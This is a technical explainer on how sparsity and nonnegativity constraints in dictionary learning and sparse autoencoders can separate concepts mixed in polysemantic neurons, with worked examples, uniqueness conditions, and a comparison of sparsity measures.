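# How Sparsity Constraints Separate Concepts Mixed in Polysemantic Neurons

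## Polysemantic neurons and the factorization of activations

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but many respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe and even harder to reason with. Researchers often address this by recording the numbers that a layer of neurons produces over many inputs and rewriting them as a product of two matrices, one of which must consist mostly of zeros. They hope that each unit in the new description will respond to a single concept.

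### Neurons with several meanings

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. In a language model, the layer produces one such vector per token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A neuron is one coordinate of this vector, and its activation on an input is the number at that coordinate. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, "neuron" usually means a coordinate in the MLP block, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a unit in the middle of that block, with its activation read after the nonlinear function.

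The nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the coordinates from all the other directions in the space. Without it, one could mix the coordinates, undo the mixing in the next set of weights, and have the same network with different "neurons". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mostly reserves the word "neuron" for layers where the coordinates are distinguished in this way.

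A concept here means a property of the input that a person could recognise, such as "legal text" or "Monday". A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a subtle property that cats and cars share but found none. The images they generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

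In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Polysemanticity is a bigger problem when one traces the connections between neurons. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine one by one.

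### Superposition

The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can use the extra directions if it tolerates some interference, meaning that when one concept is present, others appear weakly present too.

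Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, in directions at right angles to each other. When each was rarely present, the network represented more of them, in directions that overlapped.

If five concepts have directions spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. A concept present at strength 1 then produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on each of the other two concepts. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the negative readings, and adding a small negative offset before the ReLU removes the 0.31 readings as well. This works as long as the concepts seldom occur together, because the false readings add up when several are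 present at once.

The same arrangement of five evenly spaced directions in a plane also explains polysemantic neurons. If the first direction is aligned with the first neuron, the five concepts contribute 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 to that neuron's activation, so three different concepts increase it. No rotation of the directions can give each concept its own neuron, because there are five concepts and only two neurons.

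Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists ways that polysemanticity can arise without superposition. In the simplest, a layer represents fewer concepts than it has neurons, and the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. In another, the computation itself mixes quantities. For example, to multiply x by y, a network can approximate (x+y)²/4 and (x−y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first, and some of its neurons will then fire when either x or y is large.

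Bricken and colleagues describe a third way that polysemantic neurons can arise. In their example, one neuron can only be on or off, and there are four equally common inputs that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the network predicts that input's next token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two of the four, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

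How an analyst can recover the concepts depends on why the neurons are polysemantic. A rotation of the activation space is enough if there are fewer concepts than neurons and the concepts' directions are at right angles. But no rotation can recover concepts that are in superposition, so the analyst needs more directions than there are neurons.

As of late 2026, researchers disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* withdrew much of the original evidence for them, including evidence from *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote. *Zoom In* had presented a circuit in which InceptionV1 spreads a car concept over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car concept from that combination, and attributes the illegible late layers of InceptionV1 to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools.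 In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function.

That share depends on how strong an activation has to be to count, and on what counts as one function, as Cammarata says. Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, still find some neurons that are "genuinely polysemantic". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both when a prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. That neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though its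 output has one meaning.

Researchers should look at a layer's neurons before factoring its activations. The neurons may be good enough for the purpose, and even if not, they are still the baseline that the new units have to beat.

### Activations as a product of two matrices

Record the activation vectors of a layer on n inputs and set them side by side as columns. The result is the matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per input. The factorization is

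**A ≈ DZ**

With d neurons, n inputs and m new units, the shapes are:

- A, the activations: d × n
- D, the dictionary: d × m
- Z, the code: m × n

Each column of D is an atom, a direction in activation space. Each column of Z holds the coefficients for one input, which specify how much of each atom to add to reconstruct that input's activation vector. Latent i consists of atom i (column i of D) and its coefficients across all inputs (row i of Z). Latents are meant to replace neurons as the units of analysis. Much of the literature uses "feature" for the concept, the atom and the latent alike, which obscures whether the latent and its atom match a concept.

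Here is a made-up layer with three neurons and four latents, named after the concepts they stand for. The dictionary D:

| | Legal text | Monday | Korean | HTTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The code Z for four inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
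| Monday | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Korean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| HTTP | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

And their product, which should match A:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −1.6 | 0.8 |

Input 1 is a legal text that mentions a Monday. Its column is a weighted sum of two atoms: 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) = (2.0, 1.6, 0.6). If the layer had produced (2.1, 1.6, 0.5), the reconstruction error (the mean squared difference between the two vectors) would be (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.007.

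The row for neuron 2 shows it firing on legal text, an HTTP request and Korean text. In Z, each of these has its own row. But the activations of three neurons can't uniquely determine four coefficients. The code (1.6, 1.3, 0.15, 0.38) reconstructs input 1 just as well, to two decimals, and only a preference for codes with few nonzero entries rules it out.

Real cases are much larger. Bricken and colleagues had 512 neurons and between 512 and 131,072 latents, and trained on 8 billion activation vectors. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that computes the column of Z for any activation vector on demand, so they didn't need to store all 8 billion columns. The SAE also adds a constant vector to every reconstruction, which is equivalent to subtracting that vector from each column of A before factoring.

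*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) instead fits both matrices directly to a fixed set of inputs using semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF), which requires nonnegative coefficients but allows atoms of either sign. The older nonnegative version allows no negative numbers in either A or D. Because neural activations can be negative, using this version would require preprocessing that may distort them, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

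*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) writes clustering, principal component analysis, nonnegative factorization and SAEs as one problem with different constraints on D and Z, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats most unsupervised concept extraction in the same way. The notation is less unified, and the letter Z is easy to misread. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026), for example, uses a common notation for the SAE that describes one activation vector at a time.

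| Work | Factorization | Dictionary | Code | One input is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* | A ≈ ZY | Z | Y | a column |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | H ≈ WA | W | A | a column |
| *Into the Rabbit Hull* | A ≈ ZD | D | Z | a row |
| Cirillo and colleagues | x ≈ W_dec h + b_dec | W_dec | h | a single vector |

### Three places for sparsity

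A matrix is sparse if most of its entries are zero. An analyst can impose sparsity in three places in the factorization A ≈ DZ, and each choice implies a different claim about the network.

*Few active coefficients per input* means few nonzero entries in each column of Z. The claim is that any one input contains only a few of the concepts the layer can represent. In the example, input 1 has two active latents and the others have one each.

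*Few inputs per latent* means that each row of Z has few nonzero entries, so each concept is rare across the data. Bricken and colleagues measure this as feature density, the share of tokens on which a latent fires.

*Few neurons per atom* means that each column of D has few nonzero entries, so each concept uses only a few neurons. The example is far from meeting this condition, because every atom in it uses two of the three neurons.

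The rows of Z (latents) and its columns (inputs) share the same nonzero entries, so the average number of nonzeros per row rises and falls with the average per column. If 4,096 latents each fire on 1% of inputs, the average input has about 41 active latents. A limit on the number of active latents per input does not prevent an individual latent from firing on every input, because that latent adds only one nonzero coefficient to each column.

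Under superposition, we expect each atom to spread across many neurons. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script whose atom has 27 neurons with coefficients of magnitude at least 0.1, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activity best matched this latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. A separate requirement that each atom use only one neuron would just recover the original neurons.

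"Sparse" on its own usually means that few coefficients are active for each input. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) defines a strict version, in which an input's concept vector has at most s nonzero entries. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives a similar limit as its example of a sparsity constraint for SAEs.

Recent work on neurons applies the word "sparse" to A itself. Tigges and colleagues call neurons sparse because switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model's expert blocks, on each pass, raised loss by 2.9%. This is also sparsity per input, if the neurons themselves are treated as the dictionary. The number of neurons that matter can still be large. For the same 2.9% rise in loss, inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in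 the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while their number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

### The network stays as it was

Factoring a trained network's activations gives the analyst a second set of units for describing them. The network's weights don't change, so a neuron that fired on both citations and Korean text still does.

Before turning to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried changing the neurons themselves. They trained models to keep few neurons active, down to one at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, for the reason shown in the one-neuron calculation above.

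Factorizing activations does not guarantee that the new units are less polysemantic. Claflin reports in *Feature Integration Spaces* that SAEs consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity even when they reconstruct activations well. Cirillo and colleagues warn that a dictionary may also lack the concept a researcher is looking for.

Even a good latent can respond mostly to one concept in only part of its activation range. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of Bricken and colleagues' model, but 81% of the tokens that activate their Arabic latent. That share rises to 98% when the latent is strongly active and falls to 25% when it is barely active.

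## Why a sparse code can separate mixed concepts

A small reconstruction error doesn't show that the atoms match concepts, because many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well. For any invertible m × m matrix R,

**DZ = (DR)(R⁻¹Z)**

So if D and Z reproduce the activations, the dictionary DR with the code R⁻¹Z reproduces them too. Each new atom is a mixture of the old atoms, and each new coefficient is a mixture of the old coefficients.

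Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the atoms are (1, 0) for "legal text" and (0, 1) for "Monday". A legal text has the code (1, 0) and a text about a Monday has the code (0, 1). If the atoms are instead (1, 1) and (1, −1), the legal text gets the code (½, ½) and the Monday text gets (½, −½). The reconstruction is still perfect, but the first latent responds equally to both concepts.

If R only reorders or rescales the atoms, each latent still represents a single concept. Any other R mixes latents. In the example, mixing raised the number of nonzero coefficients per input from one to two. Mixing usually raises this number, because a mixture of several coefficients is zero only if they are all zero or cancel out. A limit on the number of nonzero coefficients therefore rules out most choices of R. Other constraints could also rule them out, so the case for sparsity depends on whether real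 activations are sums of a few concepts.

### Three concepts in two neurons

When there are more concepts than neurons, the code is ambiguous even if the analyst already knows the right dictionary. Take two neurons and three concepts with these atoms:

- Legal text: a₁ = (1, 0)
- Monday: a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
- Korean: a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The atoms are 120 degrees apart and add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three coefficients leaves the activation unchanged. The activation (2, 0) is 2 of the first atom, but it is also 3 of the first plus 1 of each of the others. All its codes have the form (2 + t, t, t). Here are four of them:

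| t | Code | L0 | L1 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | (3, 1, 1) | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| −2/3 | (1.33, −0.67, −0.67) | 3 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| −2 | (0, −2, −2) | 2 | 4 | 8 |

L0 is the number of nonzero coefficients, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values. Both are lowest for (2, 0, 0). Raising t above zero increases L1 because all three absolute values grow. Lowering t below zero also increases L1, because each unit takes 1 off the first absolute value but adds a total of 2 to the other two.

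A code that uses all three atoms has the lowest sum of squares, because one large coefficient adds more to the sum than several small ones. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, note that this least-squares code is always unique and easy to compute. So a constraint can produce a unique code without separating the concepts.

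The sparsest code can also be wrong. If the input contained all three concepts, with strengths 3, 1 and 1, the sparsest code would still be (2, 0, 0). No method could distinguish the two cases from this activation alone, because the layer produces the same numbers in both.

### Why the coefficients also need a sign

If an input contains legal text and Monday, each with strength 1, the activation is a₁ + a₂ = (1/2, √3/2), which equals −a₃. The true code (1, 1, 0) has an L0 and L1 of 2, while the code (0, 0, −1) has an L0 and L1 of 1. Minimizing either measure would therefore select "minus one Korean" over the two concepts that are present.

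Requiring nonnegative coefficients fixes this. The codes for the activation are (1 + t, 1 + t, t), and t can no longer be negative, so the true code, at t = 0, is the sparsest. More generally, subtracting the smallest coefficient of any nonnegative code in this layer from all three coefficients gives the only nonnegative code for the same activation with at most two active latents. Sparsity and nonnegativity together therefore recover the true code for every input that contains one or two of the concepts. They fail only when all three are present. If all three have equal strength, the activation is (0, 0), the same as for an input with none of them.

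Nonnegativity alone isn't enough here, since (3, 1, 1) has no negative entries either. It is enough for some dictionaries. *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique* (2008) shows that when all the atoms lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin, a sufficiently sparse nonnegative code is the only nonnegative code, so finding it doesn't require a sparsity penalty. The three atoms in the example surround the origin, so this result doesn't apply to them.

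### When the sparsest code is unique

An activation's sparsest code is unique if its number of nonzero coefficients is less than half the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. This holds even when coefficients can be negative. If two different codes produce the same activation, their difference is a set of coefficients with which the atoms cancel to zero, so the number of nonzero coefficients in it is at least the spark. The two codes must have at least that many nonzero coefficients between them, so if one has fewer than half the spark, the other has more than half.

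The spark is very hard to compute for a large dictionary. An easier quantity is μ, the largest overlap between two different atoms, measured as the absolute value of their cosine similarity. If p atoms of length 1 satisfy (p − 1)μ < 1, no combination of them can cancel, so the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. This gives the Donoho–Elad condition. A code is the sparsest one possible, and the only one that sparse, if

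**L0 < (1 + 1/μ)/2**

In the three-concept example, the cosine between any two atoms is −1/2, so μ = 1/2 and the bound is 1.5. The condition therefore covers only inputs with one concept. It can't be relaxed for this dictionary, because the two-concept input above has a sparser code with a negative coefficient.

Bruckstein and colleagues show that the same condition guarantees that the code with the lowest L1 also has the lowest L0. This is useful because finding the lowest L0 generally means searching through an exponentially growing number of combinations of atoms, whereas minimising L1 is a linear program that standard software can solve. Under the same condition, a greedy method that adds one atom at a time also finds the right code.

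Unlike L0, L1 depends on how the atoms are scaled. Doubling an atom's length and halving its coefficients leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged but halves that latent's contribution to L1. The analyst therefore has to fix the atoms' lengths or weight each coefficient by its atom's length. Otherwise, the optimizer can lower the penalty by lengthening atoms instead of making the code sparser.

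For a dictionary of realistic size, the guarantee is weak. With d neurons and m atoms, μ can't be lower than √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). For two neurons and three atoms this bound is 1/2, so the atoms in the example are as far apart as three atoms can be. For 512 neurons and 131,072 latents, the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, the bound is about 0.044. Even if a dictionary of that size were perfectly spread, the guarantee would cover at most 11 active latents per input. A single pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.9 would reduce that limit to one.

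The condition assumes the worst arrangement of atoms that μ allows, so a code that violates it may still be right. A dictionary with random Gaussian entries almost surely has a spark of d + 1, the highest possible value. With 512 neurons, any code with up to 256 active latents is then the sparsest one for its activations. But this larger guarantee applies only to the code with the lowest L0, which may be impractical to find.

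### Finding the dictionary too

So far we have assumed the dictionary is known, but a factorization has to learn it from the activations. It can do this because the same dictionary has to fit the activations from many inputs.

Suppose every input contains only one of the three concepts. The activations then lie along three rays, in the directions a₁, a₂ and a₃. Rotating the dictionary by 60 degrees gives the atoms −a₁, −a₂ and −a₃. These atoms can still reconstruct every activation with nonnegative coefficients, but a legal text of strength 1 is now (−a₂) + (−a₃), so its L0 and L1 both rise from 1 to 2. A rotation of 30 degrees also gives two active latents, with an L1 of about 1.73. Sparsity over the whole dataset therefore favours the dictionary whose atoms lie along the rays.

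Sparsity favors the rotated dictionary instead if the concepts always occur in pairs of equal strength. The activations are then −a₁, −a₂ and −a₃, and the rotated dictionary needs only one latent per input. Each of its latents represents a pair of concepts, so the sparsest factorization is polysemantic. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) traces the mixing of concepts in SAE latents to how often they occur together.

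### Recovery by a sparse autoencoder: a positive result

An SAE's encoder computes each coefficient in one step, by taking a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, adding a constant called the bias, and applying a ReLU. It doesn't search for the sparsest code, so it may miss the right code even when that code is provably unique.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, address both uniqueness and training. They assume that the activations are exactly a dictionary times a nonnegative code, and that, with c concepts in all:

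- each input contains at most a fixed number of concepts, however large c is;
- a concept that is present has a substantial coefficient on average;
- of the inputs that contain one concept, the share that also contain any other given concept is much less than 1/√c;
- any two concepts have directions that are nearly at right angles.

They prove that such data have a smallest dictionary, and that every other dictionary meeting the same conditions has approximately the same directions. The dictionaries can still differ in the order and scale of their atoms, and in whether one concept's atom is split into several whose weighted sum points in the original direction. Low co-occurrence matters because averaging all the inputs that contain one concept makes every other concept faint.

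The co-occurrence condition is strict. With 10,000 concepts, 1/√c is 1%, so the condition requires that far fewer than 1% of legal texts contain any other particular concept. "Monday" and "day of the week" break it, because every input that contains the first also contains the second.

Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on synthetic data with 256 concepts in 48 dimensions, where 1/√c is 1/16. The share of concepts that the SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that value.

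Their second theorem is that training will, with high probability, give every concept at least one latent whose direction almost matches it, in a number of steps that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. The theorem further assumes that the concepts' directions are random Gaussian vectors and that no concept is much rarer than the others. It also assumes that all latents share one fixed negative bias, which makes them fire more often than a concept occurs, but not too much more often, and that the SAE's output is so small that the latents don't influence one another during training.

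Because of this last simplification, the theorem requires a huge SAE. If each latent fires on a share p of inputs and each input contains s equally strong concepts, representing c concepts takes roughly c(1/p)ˢ latents. With 384 concepts, p = 0.01 and s = 3, the formula gives 384 million latents, but the researchers used 1,024 in experiments with those numbers. They attribute the gap to the interaction between latents, which the theorem leaves out. Once one latent has learned a concept, the remaining reconstruction error no longer contains it, so training does not push other latents to learn it again.

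Group Bias Adaptation, a training method proposed for real models, controls how many inputs each latent fires on, instead of how many latents fire on each input. It divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies. The default is ten groups, with targets from 10% of inputs down to 0.1%. Every 50 training steps, the method lowers the bias of latents that fire more often than their target and raises the bias of those that almost never fire. Common and rare concepts can then end up in different groups.

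On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method reconstructed activations better than an L1 penalty and, at the same average sparsity, about as well as TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients. Its latents were more consistent than TopK's across training runs with different random seeds, but the L1 penalty's latents were even more consistent in three of four comparisons. These results don't show that the latents match the model's real concepts, which are unknown. The theorem covers only the simplified method with a single group.

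### Recovery by a sparse autoencoder: a negative result

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that an SAE generally fails to recover the true code in full unless the true concepts are extremely sparse. The paper's model assumes that concepts occur independently, each absent with probability S. Its SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights to encode and decode, so a dictionary D gives the code ReLU(Dᵀa) for an activation a.

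They prove that if no two atoms have a positive overlap, the true dictionary is optimal as S approaches 1, and its code is exactly right. In that limit, almost every input that contains any concept contains only one. The other atoms have zero or negative overlap with that concept's atom, so the ReLU sets their readings to zero.

With two or more concepts, the same negative overlaps reduce the coefficients of concepts that are present. Here is what this encoder does with the three atoms of the example:

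| True code | Encoder's code | Sparsest nonnegative code |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2, 0) |

Cui and colleagues call the two effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing, and the last row is their own example of vanishing. The errors in the table come from both the layer and the encoder. In the last row, the layer gives (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) the same activation, so no analysis of that activation could tell them apart. The encoder also loses Monday, which the sparsest nonnegative code keeps. In the middle row, all of the error comes from the encoder.

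Better weights would not solve this. The legal-text latent should have a coefficient of 1 for a₁, for a₁ + a₂ and for a₁ + a₃, so its weighted sum must be zero for both a₂ and a₃. Since a₁ = −a₂ − a₃, the weighted sum must also be zero for a₁. The coefficient of 1 must then come from the bias alone, so the latent will also fire on a pure Monday text. No encoder of this form is therefore right for all inputs with one or two concepts, but a search for the sparsest nonnegative code would be.

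Two of the paper's other claims don't hold for these atoms. One is that if the atoms form a regular polygon, the true dictionary minimises reconstruction error at any level of sparsity. Suppose each concept is absent from 80% of inputs and has strength 1 in the rest. One in five nonzero activations then contains two concepts, and the SAE reconstructs these at half their correct length. Scaling all reconstructions up by 6% lowers the average error by about 6%, so the original weights weren't optimal.

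The other claim is that the solution is unique when the concepts are extremely sparse. The proof considers only inputs with a single concept, but the atoms −√2a₁, −√2a₂ and −√2a₃ also reconstruct these perfectly. With these atoms, a legal text of strength 1 gets the code (0, 0.71, 0.71), and every latent responds to two concepts. This polysemantic SAE and the correct one both have zero reconstruction error on such inputs, but the correct one has a lower L1 penalty. Its code for the legal text has an L1 norm of 1, compared with 1.41 for the polysemantic SAE, or 2 if all atoms have length 1.

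The broader conclusion that full recovery requires extremely sparse concepts is best read as applying to atoms that overlap strongly. Chen and colleagues allow several concepts per input because the concepts' directions are nearly at right angles, so each concept only slightly disturbs the others' coefficients. An analyst therefore has to consider both how much the concepts overlap and how many are present at once.

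In a synthetic test with 200 concepts in 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues found that fewer concepts activated each latent on average as the concepts became sparser. For less sparse data, they propose giving less weight to reconstruction errors on the more polysemantic neurons. They can't measure polysemanticity directly, so they use variance as a substitute, taking high variance to suggest a more monosemantic neuron.

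On the language model Pythia-160M, they scored each latent by having one language model describe the inputs that activate it most and another use that description to predict which other inputs activate it. Weighting raised the average score over 12 layers by 3.8 percentage points. This makes latents modestly easier to describe, but doesn't show that they match the true concepts. Weighting changes the SAE's training objective but not the form of its encoder, so the obstacle in the three-concept example remains.

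### Sparsity in the network's own neurons

Bricken and colleagues tried training the network itself to have few active neurons, instead of using factorization, but still got polysemantic neurons. This happened because a neuron that responds to several concepts can give a lower loss. In their one-neuron example, for instance, the loss was lower when the neuron fired for two of the four inputs than when it fired for one.

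That preference depends on the loss function. Language models train on cross-entropy, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. With squared error, the two neurons in the example do equally well. If the neuron fires for one input, the network splits its probability evenly among three tokens three quarters of the time, with an error of 2/3, so the average error is 1/2. If it fires for two, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, with an error of 1/2. An SAE usually trains on squared error, so this pressure towards polysemantic units is absent. The analyst can also add latents to the SAE, whereas the network has a fixed number of neurons.

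A sparsity penalty can even create polysemantic neurons in a network that has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity because it results from the random starting weights and the course of training. Their toy model has a hidden layer with at least as many neurons as concepts. It learns to reproduce inputs that each contain one concept, with an L1 penalty on the hidden activations.

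Every concept starts with small random weights on all the neurons. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them by the same absolute amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until each concept has a single neuron, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

Two concepts can come to share a neuron by chance. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and the neuron ends up representing only one of them. If the signs are opposite, one concept makes the neuron's activation positive and the other makes it negative, and a ReLU at the output separates them. Sharing then doesn't increase the loss, so training never undoes it.

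With c concepts and h hidden neurons, there are about c²/2 pairs of concepts. Each pair has a 1/h chance of sharing a neuron and a one-half chance of having opposite signs, which gives about c²/4h polysemantic neurons. For 256 concepts, this predicts 64 such neurons in a layer of 256 and still 4 in a layer of 4,096. The experiments followed this pattern, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Lecomte et al. also observed the mechanism in trained models.

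The toy data favour sharing because no two concepts ever occur together. If they did, they would partly cancel in the shared neuron, and training would put pressure on the network to separate them. The result also depends on how concepts are counted. An audit like Cammarata's, which treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately, would classify both sides as monosemantic because each represents one concept.

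An L1 penalty on an SAE's code doesn't carry this risk in the same form. The SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so two concepts can't share a latent by taking opposite signs. Each latent also has only one atom, so a latent that fires for two concepts with different directions can't reconstruct both accurately unless other latents contribute.

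## Measuring how sparse a code is

The simplest measure of sparsity is L0, the number of nonzero coefficients. It works well when unused coefficients are exactly zero, as they are after a ReLU. But it counts a coefficient of 0.001 the same as one of 10, and measures that account for size can rank the same codes differently. All these measures describe one code at a time, so an analyst also has to check how often each latent fires across the data.

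### Measures of a single code

Take a code with N coefficients, none of them negative, and let L2 be the square root of the sum of their squares. Besides L0 and L1 (here simply the sum of the coefficients), the common measures are:

- L1/L2, which is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero and √N if all are equal.
- (L1/L2)², the effective number of active latents. If k coefficients are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly k.
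- Hoyer's sparseness, (√N − L1/L2)/(√N − 1), which is 0 if all coefficients are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero.
- The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. With the coefficients sorted from the smallest, c₁, to the largest, it is 1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ/L1)(N − k + ½)/N.
- Kurtosis, a measure of how peaked a distribution is. A simple version is Σc⁴/(Σc²)².

Here are their values for four codes that all have an L1 of 4. A sparser code has a lower L0, L1/L2 and effective number, but a higher value on the last three measures.

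| Code | L0 | L1/L2 | (L1/L2)² | Hoyer | Gini | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (2, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | 1.63 | 2.67 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| (3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.996 |

L1 is the same for these codes because it measures only their total size. It's useful as a training penalty because the reconstruction error stops the optimizer from shrinking the whole code to zero.

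L0 and Hoyer's measure rank the last two codes in opposite orders. By L0, (2, 1, 1, 0) is sparser because it has a zero. By Hoyer's measure, (3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is much sparser because its first coefficient accounts for 99.8% of the sum of squares. The more useful ranking depends on what the three small coefficients represent. L0 overstates the number of concepts present if they are interference, while Hoyer's measure gives them almost no weight even if they are real but weak concepts.

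A count of the coefficients above some threshold depends on the threshold chosen, but the effective number needs no threshold. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) shows that the effective number never exceeds L0 and that small changes to a code change it only slightly. *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2015) connects L0 and the effective number through a family of measures, (Σc^q)^(1/(1−q)) for a code scaled to have an L1 of 1. The measure equals L0 at q = 0 and the effective number at q = 2. The ranking of the last two codes in the table reverses at q of about 0.2.

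The effective number is also informative for TopK SAEs, where L0 is normally the same for every input. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) uses the effective number as a proxy for how many latents are really in use, and adds L1/L2 to the training loss to reduce it.

Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, introduced the rescaled version so that a user could specify how sparse a factor should be. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) still uses it to compare factorizations because rescaling a vector doesn't change its score, but notes that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity.

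Kurtosis depends mostly on the largest coefficients, so it is nearly the same for (3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (4, 0, 0, 0). The textbook version, which subtracts the mean first, is exactly the same for both, because the first code is 0.9 times the second plus a constant 0.1, and neither scaling a code nor adding a constant affects that version. The textbook version is also undefined for (1, 1, 1, 1).

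### Hurley and Rickard's axioms

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, judge fifteen measures by six axioms, four of which come from the economics of inequality:

- Robin Hood: moving some of a larger coefficient to a smaller one, without reversing their order, makes a code less sparse.
- Scaling: multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number changes nothing.
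- Rising Tide: adding the same positive amount to every coefficient makes a code less sparse, unless all its coefficients were already equal.
- Cloning: joining a code to a copy of itself changes nothing.
- Bill Gates: once a coefficient is large enough, increasing it further makes the code sparser.
- Babies: appending a zero makes a code sparser.

| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
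|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| L1 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| L1/L2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Kurtosis | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
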